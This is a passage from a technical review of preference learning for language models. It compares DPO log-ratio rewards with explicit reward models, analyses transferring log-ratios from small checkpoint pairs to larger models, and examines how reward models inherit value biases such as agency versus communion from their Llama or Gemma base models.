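| General chat | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another set of mathematical problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The log-ratio has a clear advantage only on mathematics and code after training on chat. These are two of the four areas in *RM-Bench*. Lin and colleagues tested chat, instructions and summaries, but not code or reasoning, so the three studies are compatible. Nobody has explained why the log-ratio does better on those two subjects. The size of the gap also seems to depend on the models and training settings, since Liu and colleagues' log-ratios reached 77% on a version of the same chat data.

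Explicit models still score higher on more recent benchmarks. On *RMGAP* (2026), which covers diverse preferences in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, the log-ratio of a Tulu 3 model based on Llama 3.1 8B ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly. Two explicit models built on Llama 3.1 8B reached 64.7% and 68.0%, and the best explicit model reached 70.0%. This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled ones because the models were trained on different data.

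### Why wording matters more to the log-ratio

When training raises an explicit reward model's score for a preferred response, it also raises the scores of other responses with similar internal representations. These representations largely capture meaning, so the scores of paraphrases rise too.

Razin and colleagues show that the effect of an update on a log-ratio also depends on which tokens two responses share. Tokens that could fill the same place share a fixed total probability, so training that makes "yes" more likely can make "certainly" less likely, even though the two mean the same. So a response with the right meaning may lose reward when a similar response in different words gains it.

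One test used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The preferred training responses agreed in one of four fixed wordings, and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of reward learned to rank these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models ranked the pairs correctly every time, and the log-ratios did so about 2% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so the log-ratios were systematically reversing the ranking of the paraphrases.

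In a simplified case, every response is a single token and training changes only the output weights, which turn the internal representation into token probabilities. Training on a comparison between two tokens then changes only those tokens' weights. If two tokens never appear in the training data, the difference between their log-probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy. Their log-ratios are therefore exactly equal, so the log-ratio cannot rank them. An explicit reward model can still rank them using their representations.

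Token effects also appear in full-scale training. Among the common tokens that Liu and colleagues examined, DPO reduced the probability of the end-of-response token the most. The reduction was larger at smaller β, and the models wrote longer answers.

Several other explanations have less support. Some researchers suggested that a log-ratio is harder to learn because its network must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues prove that a network can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. Suppose the reference writes a correct answer once in a million attempts. Tripling the probability of every correct answer raises their log-ratios above those of the wrong answers by about 1.1β, but the policy still writes a correct answer only three times in a million. In their experiment, a model with one billion parameters learned to recognise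 routes that visit every point of a ten-point network exactly once. Its log-ratio ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, against 98.0% for an explicit reward model, but the model never produced a valid route.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* proposes further causes. One is that DPO applies its loss to every token, whereas an explicit model is scored only at the end of a response. Another is that a difference between two models' log-probabilities may be harder to optimise. The gap remained when Razin and colleagues trained explicit models on the representations of all tokens, and when they trained policy-based rewards with no reference. This evidence suggests that the main weakness is computing the reward from token probabilities rather than subtracting a reference.

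### When the loss falls but the worse response stays more likely

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* raises a different objection to DPO. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a learned reward only if the optimal policy gives the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. By the formula above, this requires

log( π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) > −( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ) / β

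where y₁ is the preferred response. The condition fails if the reference favours the rejected response too strongly for the reward to compensate.

The example with responses A, B and C shows how this happens. The rewards stay the same, and β rises from 1 to 2.

| Response | Reward | Reference | Optimal policy, β = 1 | Optimal policy, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.69 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
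| B | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| C | 1.39 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

At β = 2, the optimal policy ranks the responses in the opposite order to people. Suppose DPO trains on a label that prefers C to A. The loss on this label falls from 0.69 at the start to 0.12 at the optimum, where C's log-ratio exceeds A's by 2.08. Yet the optimal policy is still twice as likely to write A as C, while the reference was six times as likely. The updates also weaken during training, because the weight that DPO gives this label falls from 0.50 to 0.11. Yang and colleagues use the term "undesirable solution space" for the set of policies that favour the worse response, but less strongly than the reference does.

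In their theorem, they make the stronger claim that DPO and reinforcement learning have different objectives whenever the condition fails. This doesn't follow if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. In the proof, they take a pair that violates the condition, raise the preferred response's probability slightly above the optimum, and show that the loss falls. But they leave out the labels where people chose the other response. In the example, people prefer A to C in one label out of nine, and the loss on those labels rises. Averaged over both kinds of label, the loss is lowest when the log-ratios differ by exactly 2.08, the same difference that reinforcement learning would reach. If people preferred C in every label, DPO would widen the difference without limit, but it would do the same for pairs that satisfy the condition.

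Even according to the paper's own appendix, the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever response the optimal policy favours. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) derives the same policy for both methods when they use the same β, with no condition on the reference policy, even if the labellers' preferences differ.

The warning about the policy still holds, and it applies equally to reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of the preference pairs violated the condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that the policy ranks many pairs wrongly at that setting. But the exact figure depends on the scale of the reward. The reward added only 0.20 on average to the difference in log-probability, which at β = 0.1 means a reward difference of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would then choose the better response just 50.5%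 of the time. Larger reward differences would produce fewer violations, though probably still many, because the reference's log-probability differences had a standard deviation of 46.69. Much of that spread is probably due to length, since a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens.

Yang and colleagues also deliberately weakened the reference by training it on rejected responses. Starting from these models, DPO won 15 to 17% of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. Their own method, which adds a margin to the loss so that the policy itself favors the preferred response, won 24 to 28%. In these runs the reference and the starting network changed together, and the benchmark measured the policy's text. A bad reference clearly harms the policy, but the results don't show whether it also makes the log-ratio a worse judge.

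### The sharpness of the reference

Two references can rank responses identically and still differ in sharpness, meaning how unevenly they spread probability. Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, points out that DPO gives developers no separate control over this, and proposes to weight the two log-probabilities independently. The reward then becomes

β log π(y|x) − γ log π_ref(y|x)

and ordinary DPO is the case γ = β. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref^(γ/β) exp(r/β), so lowering γ has the same effect on it as flattening the reference.

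Squaring the reference probabilities in the example and rescaling them gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 for A, B and C. With β = 1 and the same preferences, DPO then gives a policy of 0.58, 0.29 and 0.13, with A again twice as likely as B. Setting γ to 0.5 restores the original 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. The differences in reward are the same in every case. With ideal data, sharpness is therefore another part of the choice of coordinates, and Cho's complaint applies to the policy, not the reward.

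In actual training, γ could also affect which comparisons the network learns from. Cho analyses a simplified loss that is zero once a pair clears its margin. With a large γ, this loss is zero on nearly all pairs that the reference ranks wrongly, so the network learns almost only from pairs that the reference already ranks correctly. Ordinary DPO instead gives every pair the same weight at the start of training. With γ = 0, the reference drops out of the loss, and Cho notes that SimPO effectively does this and uses a constant margin instead.

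### An experiment that could settle the matter

Existing experiments often change several things at once, such as the reference and the starting network. Benchmarks of generated text also measure the policy, which should depend on the reference anyway. A decisive experiment would keep the starting network and training pairs fixed and change only the reference. Researchers would choose a reward and use the Bradley-Terry model to generate as many labels from it as they wanted, including repeated labels for the same pair. They would then compare the log-ratio differences from each reference with the true reward differences on held-out pairs, paraphrases and new subjects. Runs with the same reference but different random seeds would show how much disagreement to expect by chance.

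The researchers would repeat this with ten, a hundred and a thousand times as many comparisons. If the disagreement between references shrank to the level of disagreement between random seeds, the reference would matter only because data are limited. If it levelled off above that, they would try larger networks next. If the disagreement then shrank as the networks grew, that would suggest the problem that Gopalan and colleagues describe, in which a network can represent only some policies and the reference determines which rewards it can express. If the disagreement persisted at every size, the likely cause would be the training procedure, which would be producing different rewards from different references even though the data and the network allowed the same one.

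## Whether the reward carries over to another base model

Reinforcement learning on a large language model takes a lot of computation, mainly because the model has to generate many long responses during training. Developers could avoid much of this by training a small model and transferring what it learned to a larger one. This is easy with an explicit reward model, which is a separate network that can score any text. The log-ratio instead comes from a checkpoint pair, the same model saved before and after some training, and both checkpoints have tendencies of their own. If their log-ratio is a true reward, it should still train a third model with different tendencies about as well as the original reward would.

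### The transfer rule

Let π_before and π_after be the two checkpoints and π_S the new base model. Suppose a developer trains the new model on the pair's log-ratio and penalises it, with weight α, for moving away from its own starting point:

E_{y∼π}[ log( π_after(y|x) / π_before(y|x) ) ] − α KL(π‖π_S)

This is the penalised objective again, with a new reward and a new reference, so its optimum is again a tilt:

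π_new(y|x) = π_S(y|x) ( π_after(y|x) / π_before(y|x) )^(1/α) / Z_S(x)

Here Z_S(x) makes the probabilities of all complete responses sum to one. If the pair came from training to the optimum on a reward r with penalty weight β, the ratio is proportional to exp(r/β), and the new model's probabilities are proportional to π_S exp(r/(αβ)). Training the new model directly on r with a penalty weight of αβ would have given the same policy. The developer does not need to know r, and Z_S(x) absorbs the unknown constant for each prompt.

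In the example with responses A, B and C, training multiplied the three probabilities by 0.5, 1 and 4. If a new base model gives the responses probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, multiplying these by the same factors (α = 1) gives 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, which sum to 1.2.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| New base | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| After transfer, α = 1 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| After transfer, α = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
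| After imitating the old trained model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

C has the highest reward and its probability more than triples, but with α = 1 the new model still writes B most often. This is because B was seven times as likely as C under the new base, and the reward raises C relative to B by a factor of only four. So a reward can carry over perfectly without reproducing the old model's behaviour. The new model's log-ratios against its own base are −0.88, −0.18 and 1.20, each 0.18 below the original, so the differences between them are unchanged. Imitation carries over the old model's behaviour but not its reward, since it makes A more likely than the new base did even though A has the lowest reward.

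The result depends on having the right earlier checkpoint. A developer who wrongly believed that the old model had started from 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 would end up with 0.44, 0.51 and 0.05, which nearly eliminates the best response. A wrong reference does not cancel here as it does in plain distillation. Identifiability research studies transfer between environments, but in this case only the reference changes, since every language model works by appending tokens to a text.

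### Applying the rule one token at a time

Nobody can compute Z_S(x) for a real language model, so practical methods usually apply the rule to each token separately and rescale over the possible next tokens. This per-token rule is different from the original, and the example with two-token responses shows how large the error can be.

In that example, the reward is 2 for writing c after a, and 0 otherwise. The old base gave all choices equal probability, and training raised its chance of a from 0.5 to 0.81. Suppose the new base also has a 0.5 chance of starting with a, but only a 0.1 chance of following it with c. With α = 1, the correct rule gives "a then c" a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 × e², "a then d" a weight of 0.5 × 0.9, and the responses starting with b a total weight of 0.5, so the chance of a is 0.62. The token rule multiplies the new base's chances of a and b by the old model's ratios for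 each, which gives a chance of 0.81 for a.

The token rule overrates a because a's log-ratio of 0.48 includes V, the value of the old model's possible continuations, and the old model was much more likely than the new base to write c after a. Both rules give c a probability of 0.45 after a, so the whole error is in the first token. As a result, the token rule makes "a then d" 2.3 times as likely as all responses starting with b combined, although these have the same reward of zero and the new base gave them nearly equal probability.

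Under the token rule, the chance of a is 0.81 however often the new base writes c after a. The correct chance would be 0.50 if the new base never wrote c after a, and 0.87 if it wrote c nine times in ten. The rule therefore makes a too likely for a weaker model, which is less able to follow it with c, and not likely enough for a stronger one.

Potential shaping explains when this matters. The old model's values are a potential, and potentials cancel over a complete response, so the new model still reaches 0.62 if training credits each token with the sum of all log-ratios from that token to the end. The problem arises when training credits each token with only its own log-ratio, which researchers describe as using a discount factor of zero. They often accept this because sums over thousands of tokens are very noisy.

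### Emulated fine-tuning and early evidence

The first experiments of this kind applied the token rule during text generation instead of training the new model. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* introduced this method, called emulated fine-tuning. To imitate a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, for instance, it adds the log-ratio between the 7-billion chat model and the 7-billion base model to the log-probabilities of the 70-billion base. With GPT-4 as judge, this closed an average of nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small and large fine-tuned models across three model families, and less of the gap in helpfulness.

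If fine-tuning changed different models in the same way, that would explain why a reward can carry over between model sizes. To test this, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-model Control*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B on the same 52,000 instructions. Fine-tuning favoured and suppressed much the same tokens in all three. They then trained a network of 110 million parameters to correct the outputs of a frozen Llama 2 7B, and added its corrections to the outputs of other models. Mistral's win rate against an older OpenAI model rose from 6.8% to 33.3%, and that of Llama 2 70B from 11.6% to 49.8%. Direct fine-tuning did much better, at 79.9% for Mistral.

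Their baseline is a better test of the log-ratio itself. They fine-tuned a 110-million-parameter model on the same data and applied the log-ratio between its tuned and untuned versions to larger models. This raised Llama 2 13B only from 5.3% to 10.5% and lowered the 70-billion-parameter model from 11.6% to 8.6%. If the small pair learned little from fine-tuning, its log-ratio has little to transfer, even if the algebra is valid. The correction network did better, but it was not the log-ratio of any two policies, so its success is not evidence either way on whether log-ratios are rewards.

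### Direct on-policy distillation

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test so far. In its method, Direct-OPD, the new model writes its own responses. At each position, the method takes the 16 tokens most likely under the new model, scores each by the log-ratio of its probabilities under a pair of small checkpoints, and adjusts the new model's probabilities to match the scores. A KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

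The main experiment used the pair R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and JustRL-1.5B, the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Scores are the average percentage of correct answers on AIME, a US school math competition, over 32 attempts per problem.

| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pair (reinforcement learning) | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
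| Qwen3-1.7B (transfer) | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B (transfer) | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B (transfer) | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

Two of the three students were better than JustRL-1.5B before training, and both improved. When R1-Distill-7B simply imitated JustRL-1.5B, its AIME 2024 score fell from 56.7 to about 50, close to the small model's 51.3. These results show, in real models, the contrast between the second and last rows of the earlier table. A second pair, Nemotron-1.5B before and after training with a method called QuestA, raised Qwen3-1.7B to 59.0 and R1-Distill-7B from 56.3 to 61.2.

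Feng and colleagues also checked whether the students were imitating the small model that supplied the signal in some less obvious way. They counted how many of a student's most likely tokens were also among the small model's most likely tokens. In transfers between different model families, this overlap stayed low throughout training, so the students improved without coming to resemble the small model.

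The method takes little compute. The Qwen3-1.7B run took about four hours on eight A100 processors. In a separate comparison, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning on 32 processors took about 160 hours for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 320 hours for a 7-billion-parameter one. Training the small model and transferring the shift to the larger one gave a better AIME 2025 score than training the larger model directly for a comparable time, except when the small model had trained for only 300 steps.

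All of these runs used the token rule and cut training responses off after 2,048 tokens, although the tests allowed 31,744. In many cases the student had probably not reached an answer by then, so the signal rewarded beginnings that had worked for the small model rather than correct answers. The two-token example suggests that a stronger student would get too little credit for beginnings that only it can finish correctly, which may limit the gain.

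### The missing scale and unreliable regions

The log-ratio of a checkpoint pair determines only r/β. The size of the reward can't be recovered from the pair, because it comes with no record of human choices that could set the scale. Setting α = 1 copies the original run's balance between reward and penalty, but that balance may not suit another model. Changing it can change which response ranks first. In the three-response example, B ranks first at α = 1 and C at α = 0.5.

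Feng and colleagues found that the best fixed value of α differs between teacher-student pairs. They therefore let it vary during training. When the average log-ratio over the student's likely tokens is positive, α goes up by 1%, and when it is negative, α goes down by 1%. It is tempting to read this average as the student's current reward, but for complete responses it obeys the identity

E_{y∼π}[ log( π_after(y|x) / π_before(y|x) ) ] = KL(π‖π_before) − KL(π‖π_after)

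so its sign only indicates which of the two checkpoints the student resembles more. An untrained Qwen3-1.7B resembled the earlier one. On a set of 64 long responses, its running total drifted negative every time.

The experiments support this, since a higher average log-ratio went with better test scores for some pairs and worse scores for others. Training on responses of about 6,000 tokens moved Qwen3-1.7B further in the small model's direction than training on responses of about 2,000 tokens, but it scored 45.6 instead of 48.8 on the two AIME sets combined. Feng and colleagues suspect that the late parts of long responses lowered the score, because the small models rarely produce such text.

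A log-ratio depends on the ratio between two probabilities, regardless of how small they are. If one checkpoint gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other one in a hundred million, the log-ratio is 4.6, the same as for a rise from 0.5% to 50%. The rise to 50% is a large change in behaviour, but the difference between the two tiny probabilities may be an accident in a region where neither model received much training. A strong student can easily reach such regions when its penalty is weak, and it will then learn from these accidental differences. Emulated fine-tuning had a similar problem, and switching off the correction for unlikely tokens did little to solve it. The mildest cut-off reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, while stricter ones increased them to about 0.35.

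### Going beyond the teacher

If the log-ratio is the reward, a developer can also give it more weight than the original training did. Let λ be the weight on the log-ratio against a KL penalty of weight 1, so that λ = 1 reproduces the trained model, here called the teacher. Lin, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove in *DreOPD* that as λ grows, the average true reward of the optimal policy changes at the rate Var(r)/β, which is never negative. In the three-response example, the average rises from 0.35 at λ = 1 to 0.55 at 1.25 and 1.03 at 2. Under the reward reading, more weight can therefore lower the average true reward only if training misses the optimum.

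In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 1.5. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, and separately on programming, then distilled each resulting teacher back into the original model. At a weight of 1, the student matched its teacher. At 1.25 it did better, averaging 48.0 against the teacher's 46.0 on four mathematics competitions and 62.1 against 61.2 on three programming tests. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher's average only to 46.9. At 1.5, training could become unstable and the results worse. Yang and colleagues think this happened because the student exploited tokens with misleadingly large log-ratios.

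Part of the gain at 1.25 may arise only because the teachers had not finished training. When Yang and colleagues trained the teachers for 1,200 steps instead of 500 or fewer, the student's lead in mathematics shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3, but its lead in programming grew from 0.9 to 1.2.

*The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* did not reproduce the benefit. It used a weight of λ = 1.25 on four pairs of models, with the same checkpoint as student and reference, and the student fell below its teacher on all four. On Qwen3-4B the student scored 48.8, down from 62.8 before any training. On the one pair for which the paper varies the weight, every value above 1 hurt performance. The paper attributes this to sampling noise, so the reward itself could still be correct. The method scores only the one token sampled at each position, and the variance from that sampling grows with the square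 of λ − 1. In the paper's measurements, the variance rose 12.6-fold between λ = 1 and λ = 2.

Fang, Wang and Pei (2026), in *D2-OPD*, blame the distance between the target and the teacher instead. A fixed weight multiplies log-ratios that are small at some positions and huge at others, so the target may stay close to the teacher at one position and move far from it at another. They cap the KL divergence between target and teacher at every position. With their usual cap of 1, a group of tokens with a total probability of one in a million under the teacher can receive at most 12% of the target's probability. They also compute the update over the teacher's 16 most likely tokens instead of one sampled token.

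Their main test distilled Qwen3-8B into the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 19.6 on three competitions before training. Plain imitation raised the average to 27.6, the method of Yang and colleagues to 32.1, Direct-OPD to 34.1 and their own method to 47.2. Their method reached 34.2 without any step beyond the teacher, and 43.3 with the step but without the cap. Here, most of the gain came from following the log-ratios, and a smaller part came from capping how far the method followed them. They ran each configuration once and tested only Qwen3 models on mathematics.

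### Which earlier model to subtract

When the student is not the teacher's own starting point, the reference can be either the teacher's earlier checkpoint, which the reward reading requires, or the student itself, which is easier to obtain. In the three-response example with a weight of 1.25, the target is 0.23, 0.27 and 0.51 if the reference is the teacher's earlier checkpoint, and 0.29, 0.21 and 0.50 if it is the new base. The new base puts A above B even though B has the higher reward, because the new base writes much more B than the teacher does and the method treats that difference between the models as evidence against B.

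Yang and colleagues' results match this prediction. When they distilled their 4-billion-parameter teachers into a 1.7-billion-parameter student, subtracting the teacher's earlier checkpoint gave better results than subtracting the student, in both mathematics and programming. But the wrong reference can still help. When they distilled a 30-billion-parameter teacher, whose earlier checkpoint was unavailable, into a 4-billion-parameter student, using the student as the reference with a weight of 1.25 scored 45.3, compared with 42.6 for plain imitation.

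Fang and colleagues found a slight difference in the other direction. Their method reached 44.3 with the teacher's earlier checkpoint alone as the reference, 45.1 with the student alone, and 47.2 with a mix of the two. A difference of 0.8 between single runs means little, but it gives no sign that the true reference, the earlier checkpoint, had an advantage. On the reward reading, only the log-ratio against that checkpoint is a reward, while the log-ratio against the student is only the gap between two models of different sizes.

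Lin and colleagues went further by deliberately degrading the reference. Their models turn noise into an image in steps, predicting a direction of movement, or velocity, at each one. The student is trained to match the teacher's velocity plus a quarter of the difference between the teacher's and the reference's. Rounding the reference's velocities to 8 bits raised the student's average score over seven automatic measures from 0.984 to 0.994, on a scale set by the best and worst models in the comparison. Most of the gain came from rendering text correctly and from aesthetic ratings, while the three scores meant to predict human preference hardly moved. Coarser rounding to 4 bits lost nearly all of the gain.

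The justification assumes that a degraded model differs from the original along the same reward, but in the opposite direction. This is hard to believe, because rounding errors have no obvious connection with any reward. A simpler explanation is that the student needs a contrast between a better and a worse model, and that several contrasts would work. However, the improvement is small, and all the models in the experiment came from the same base model.

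### Teachers trained without a penalty

The transfer rule recovers a reward only if the teacher is the optimum of a KL-penalised objective. This condition appears in the papers, and Lin and colleagues state it explicitly. But Yang and colleagues trained their mathematics and programming teachers with a KL coefficient of zero, as did Feng and colleagues for the teachers they trained themselves. Feng and colleagues also used JustRL-1.5B and the QuestA model, which other teams had trained, and give no KL settings for them.

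If training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for moving away from the reference policy, then every policy that always answers correctly is optimal. Under such a policy, wrong answers have a log-ratio of minus infinity. Real runs stop long before reaching one, and what their log-ratios mean depends on how training changed the policy.

The log-ratio can still be read as a reward if each update maximises the average reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the previous policy, rather than from the original one. By the tilt formula, each update then multiplies the probability of every response by exp(ηr) and rescales. After n updates the policy is proportional to π_before exp(nηr), which is exactly the optimum for a penalty weight of β = 1/(nη), although the run had no such penalty. The log-ratio is therefore proportional to the reward, and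 its scale grows with the number of updates. This would fit the weaker transfer from Feng and colleagues' 300-step checkpoint. Practical algorithms also limit the size of each update, but more crudely, and ordinary gradient steps can badly distort the reward differences, as the three-response example showed for an unfinished run.

Anyone with a teacher and its reference checkpoint can test whether their log-ratio reflects only the reward. When the reward is 1 or 0, a log-ratio that equals it up to scale and a constant can take only two values for each problem, one for all correct answers and one for all wrong ones. The test is to sample a few hundred responses to a problem and compare their log-ratios. If those of correct answers differ from each other as much as they differ from those of wrong answers, then much of the log-ratio reflects something besides the reward, such as style or length.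 There is some reason to expect this, because Yang and colleagues found that their students wrote longer responses as the weight increased, and suggest that the log-ratio may favour length for its own sake.

### A reward or a useful direction

The successes show that the change in a small model can guide a larger one towards better answers. This only requires the log-ratio to be higher, on average, for tokens that lead to good answers. To serve as a reward, the log-ratio must also give the right differences between responses, including responses that the small model would never have written.

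*The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* reports an experiment that comes close to separating the two. The paper's method trains the student's internal representations to match the teacher's, then moves the target a little further along the change that reinforcement learning made. The experiment replaced that change with others of equal size. A 1.5-billion-parameter student had the following averages on three competitions.

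| Direction of the extra step | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.50 |
| Towards the starting checkpoint | 53.90 |
| Random | 55.04 |
| Away from an unrelated model | 54.75 |
| The change made by reinforcement learning | 56.38 |

The true direction did best, but a random one gave more than a quarter of the same gain. The true direction's score of 56.38 is an average over three runs, and a separate single run reached only 55.4, barely above the random direction's score. The experiment can't show what happens between different models, because it moves representations rather than log-ratios and the student is the teacher's own starting checkpoint. But it shows that a higher score after moving in a direction is weak evidence that the direction encodes a reward.

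The question is harder to answer in mathematics because nobody disagrees about which solutions are correct. Every capable base model already produces some correct solutions, and habits such as checking one's work help almost any model produce more. A shift toward such habits would raise the scores of all the students in these experiments, whether or not it contained a usable measure of how good an answer is.

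Conflicting preferences are more informative. In an experiment with emulated fine-tuning, two 7-billion-parameter models were trained by DPO, one on comparisons of helpfulness and the other on comparisons of harmlessness. Their log-ratios conflict on requests such as how to steal a neighbour's guitars. Adding the two log-ratios to a 70-billion-parameter base model in varying proportions produced a smooth range from more helpful to less harmful behaviour, and a better trade-off than the small base allowed. The two log-ratios therefore kept their separate meanings in the larger model. However, the small and large models belonged to the same family, GPT-4 was the judge, and the range of behaviour doesn't show whether the sizes of the reward differences carried over.

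A test on contested preferences could show whether the reward itself carries over or only a general improvement. Researchers would recruit two groups who disagree about, say, how blunt an assistant's criticism should be, and train the same small model separately on each group's comparisons with a known KL penalty. They would then apply the change from each training run to a base model from another family and have both groups judge the results. If only a general improvement had carried over, both groups would prefer both new models to the base. If the rewards had carried over, each group would prefer the model built from its own judgments. The reward computed from each trained small model and its original would also predict, through the Bradley-Terry model, how often that group chooses one of the new model's responses over another.

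That last prediction is the hardest, because the new model words its responses differently. Razin and colleagues found that a log-ratio can rank responses perfectly in one wording and backwards in another. If the small pairs predicted the groups' choices between responses in their own style but not between the new model's responses, the transfer would have failed because of the change in wording, even if every group liked its own model best. Training the new base model directly on the same comparisons would then show how much was lost in the transfer.

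## How much of the base model's values a learned reward keeps

A log-ratio reward may keep some of the reference policy's tendencies, because its formula contains π_ref. An explicit reward model may also depend on a language model, even though neither its score nor its loss contains π_ref, because developers rarely train one from scratch. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) describes the usual recipe: copy the weights of a pre-trained language model, replace the last layer with a random one that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole network to fit the comparisons. Two developers with the same comparisons but different language models therefore start from different weights, and with limited data they may end up with different rewards.

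### Love and freedom

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for such differences by having ten public reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Gemma 2 scored about 256,000 tokens, and models built on Llama 3 scored about 128,000. Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, and the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest.

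The evidence from all ten models was weaker. Whether two reward models shared a base model explained about a quarter of the variation in how similarly they ranked the tokens, but little of this effect remained once the analysis included each model's position on the RewardBench leaderboard. The three highest-placed models all used Gemma, though, so the effects of leaderboard position and base model are hard to separate.

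*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by much the same team, measured the contrast with word lists from psychology. One list sorts words into agency, which covers an individual's own goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which covers relationships (love, family, friendship). Ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, scored these words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

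As answers to a question about the best thing, agency words ranked higher with the Llama-based models and communion words with the Gemma-based ones. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, which rules out the explanation that each family gives certain words high scores whatever the question.

The effect was of medium size, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a random member of the higher group would score above a random member of the lower one about 61% of the time at a d of 0.4. The Llama-based models favored agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones. Their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

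A second word list covers five moral concerns. As answers for the best thing, words about authority and fairness ranked higher with Llama, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity ranked higher with Gemma. For the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so the more mundane explanation remains possible for those three.

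These public models differ in size as well as base. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion. Their developers also did not all use the same data.

### Two unrelated models as a checkpoint pair

If the contrast comes from the base models, it should exist before any reward training. Christian and colleagues found it in the word probabilities of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, both in the instruction-tuned versions and in the versions trained only to predict text.

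They then compared the two models using a log-ratio reward, which any two models define. They treated Gemma as the model before training and Llama as the model after it, although neither was trained from the other. The result is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

The raw log-ratio was of little use. As in the transfer experiments, tiny probabilities can produce large log-ratios, and a vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens that neither model would ever produce. Suppose "Freedom" has a probability of 10% under Gemma and 50% under Llama, while a stray fragment of computer code has one in a trillion and one in a billion. Their log-ratios are 1.61 and 6.91. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

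½ (p + q) (log q − log p)

where p is the probability under Gemma and q the probability under Llama. "Freedom" now scores 0.48, and the fragment scores less than one hundred-millionth.

To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". They then tried to recover those words by comparing the copy with the original. The weighted log-ratio did as well as any of the eight measures they tried. It is also convenient because swapping the two models only changes the sign of every score.

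The weighting distorts the relative sizes of the rewards. In the example with responses A, B and C, the log-ratio rewards of −0.69, 0 and 1.39 become −0.31, 0 and 0.35. The gap between B and C was twice the gap between A and B, but the two gaps are now nearly equal. No choice of β would make the trained policy optimal for the new scores. The weighted log-ratio shows where two models visibly differ, but it is no longer the reward that the inverted formula recovers.

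Among the 85,517 tokens that the two vocabularies share, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score. A pair of asterisks, which marks bold text, had the lowest, and "Love" had the second lowest. The comparison evidently reflects formatting habits as well as anything one might call a value.

Christian and colleagues repeated the comparison for every pairing of seven Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and three Gemma 2 models, with 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size. The comparisons are far from independent because they reuse the same ten models from two families, but they show that the contrast is not limited to the smallest models.

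### Training on identical comparisons

The best evidence that the base model matters comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, both instruction-tuned, and used the same comparisons, loss and settings for each. The comparisons came from Skywork, which has about 77,000, and from subsets of Unified Feedback ranging from 13,000 to 106,000. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and ranked the agency and communion words for the "greatest thing" question.

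On Skywork, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the next few, and stayed roughly constant from about a third of the way through training. Both models moved towards each other, with the Gemma-based model coming to rank "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, and the Llama-based model coming to rank "families" higher and "decision" lower. The comparisons therefore contained some information about these words, but not enough to make the two models agree.

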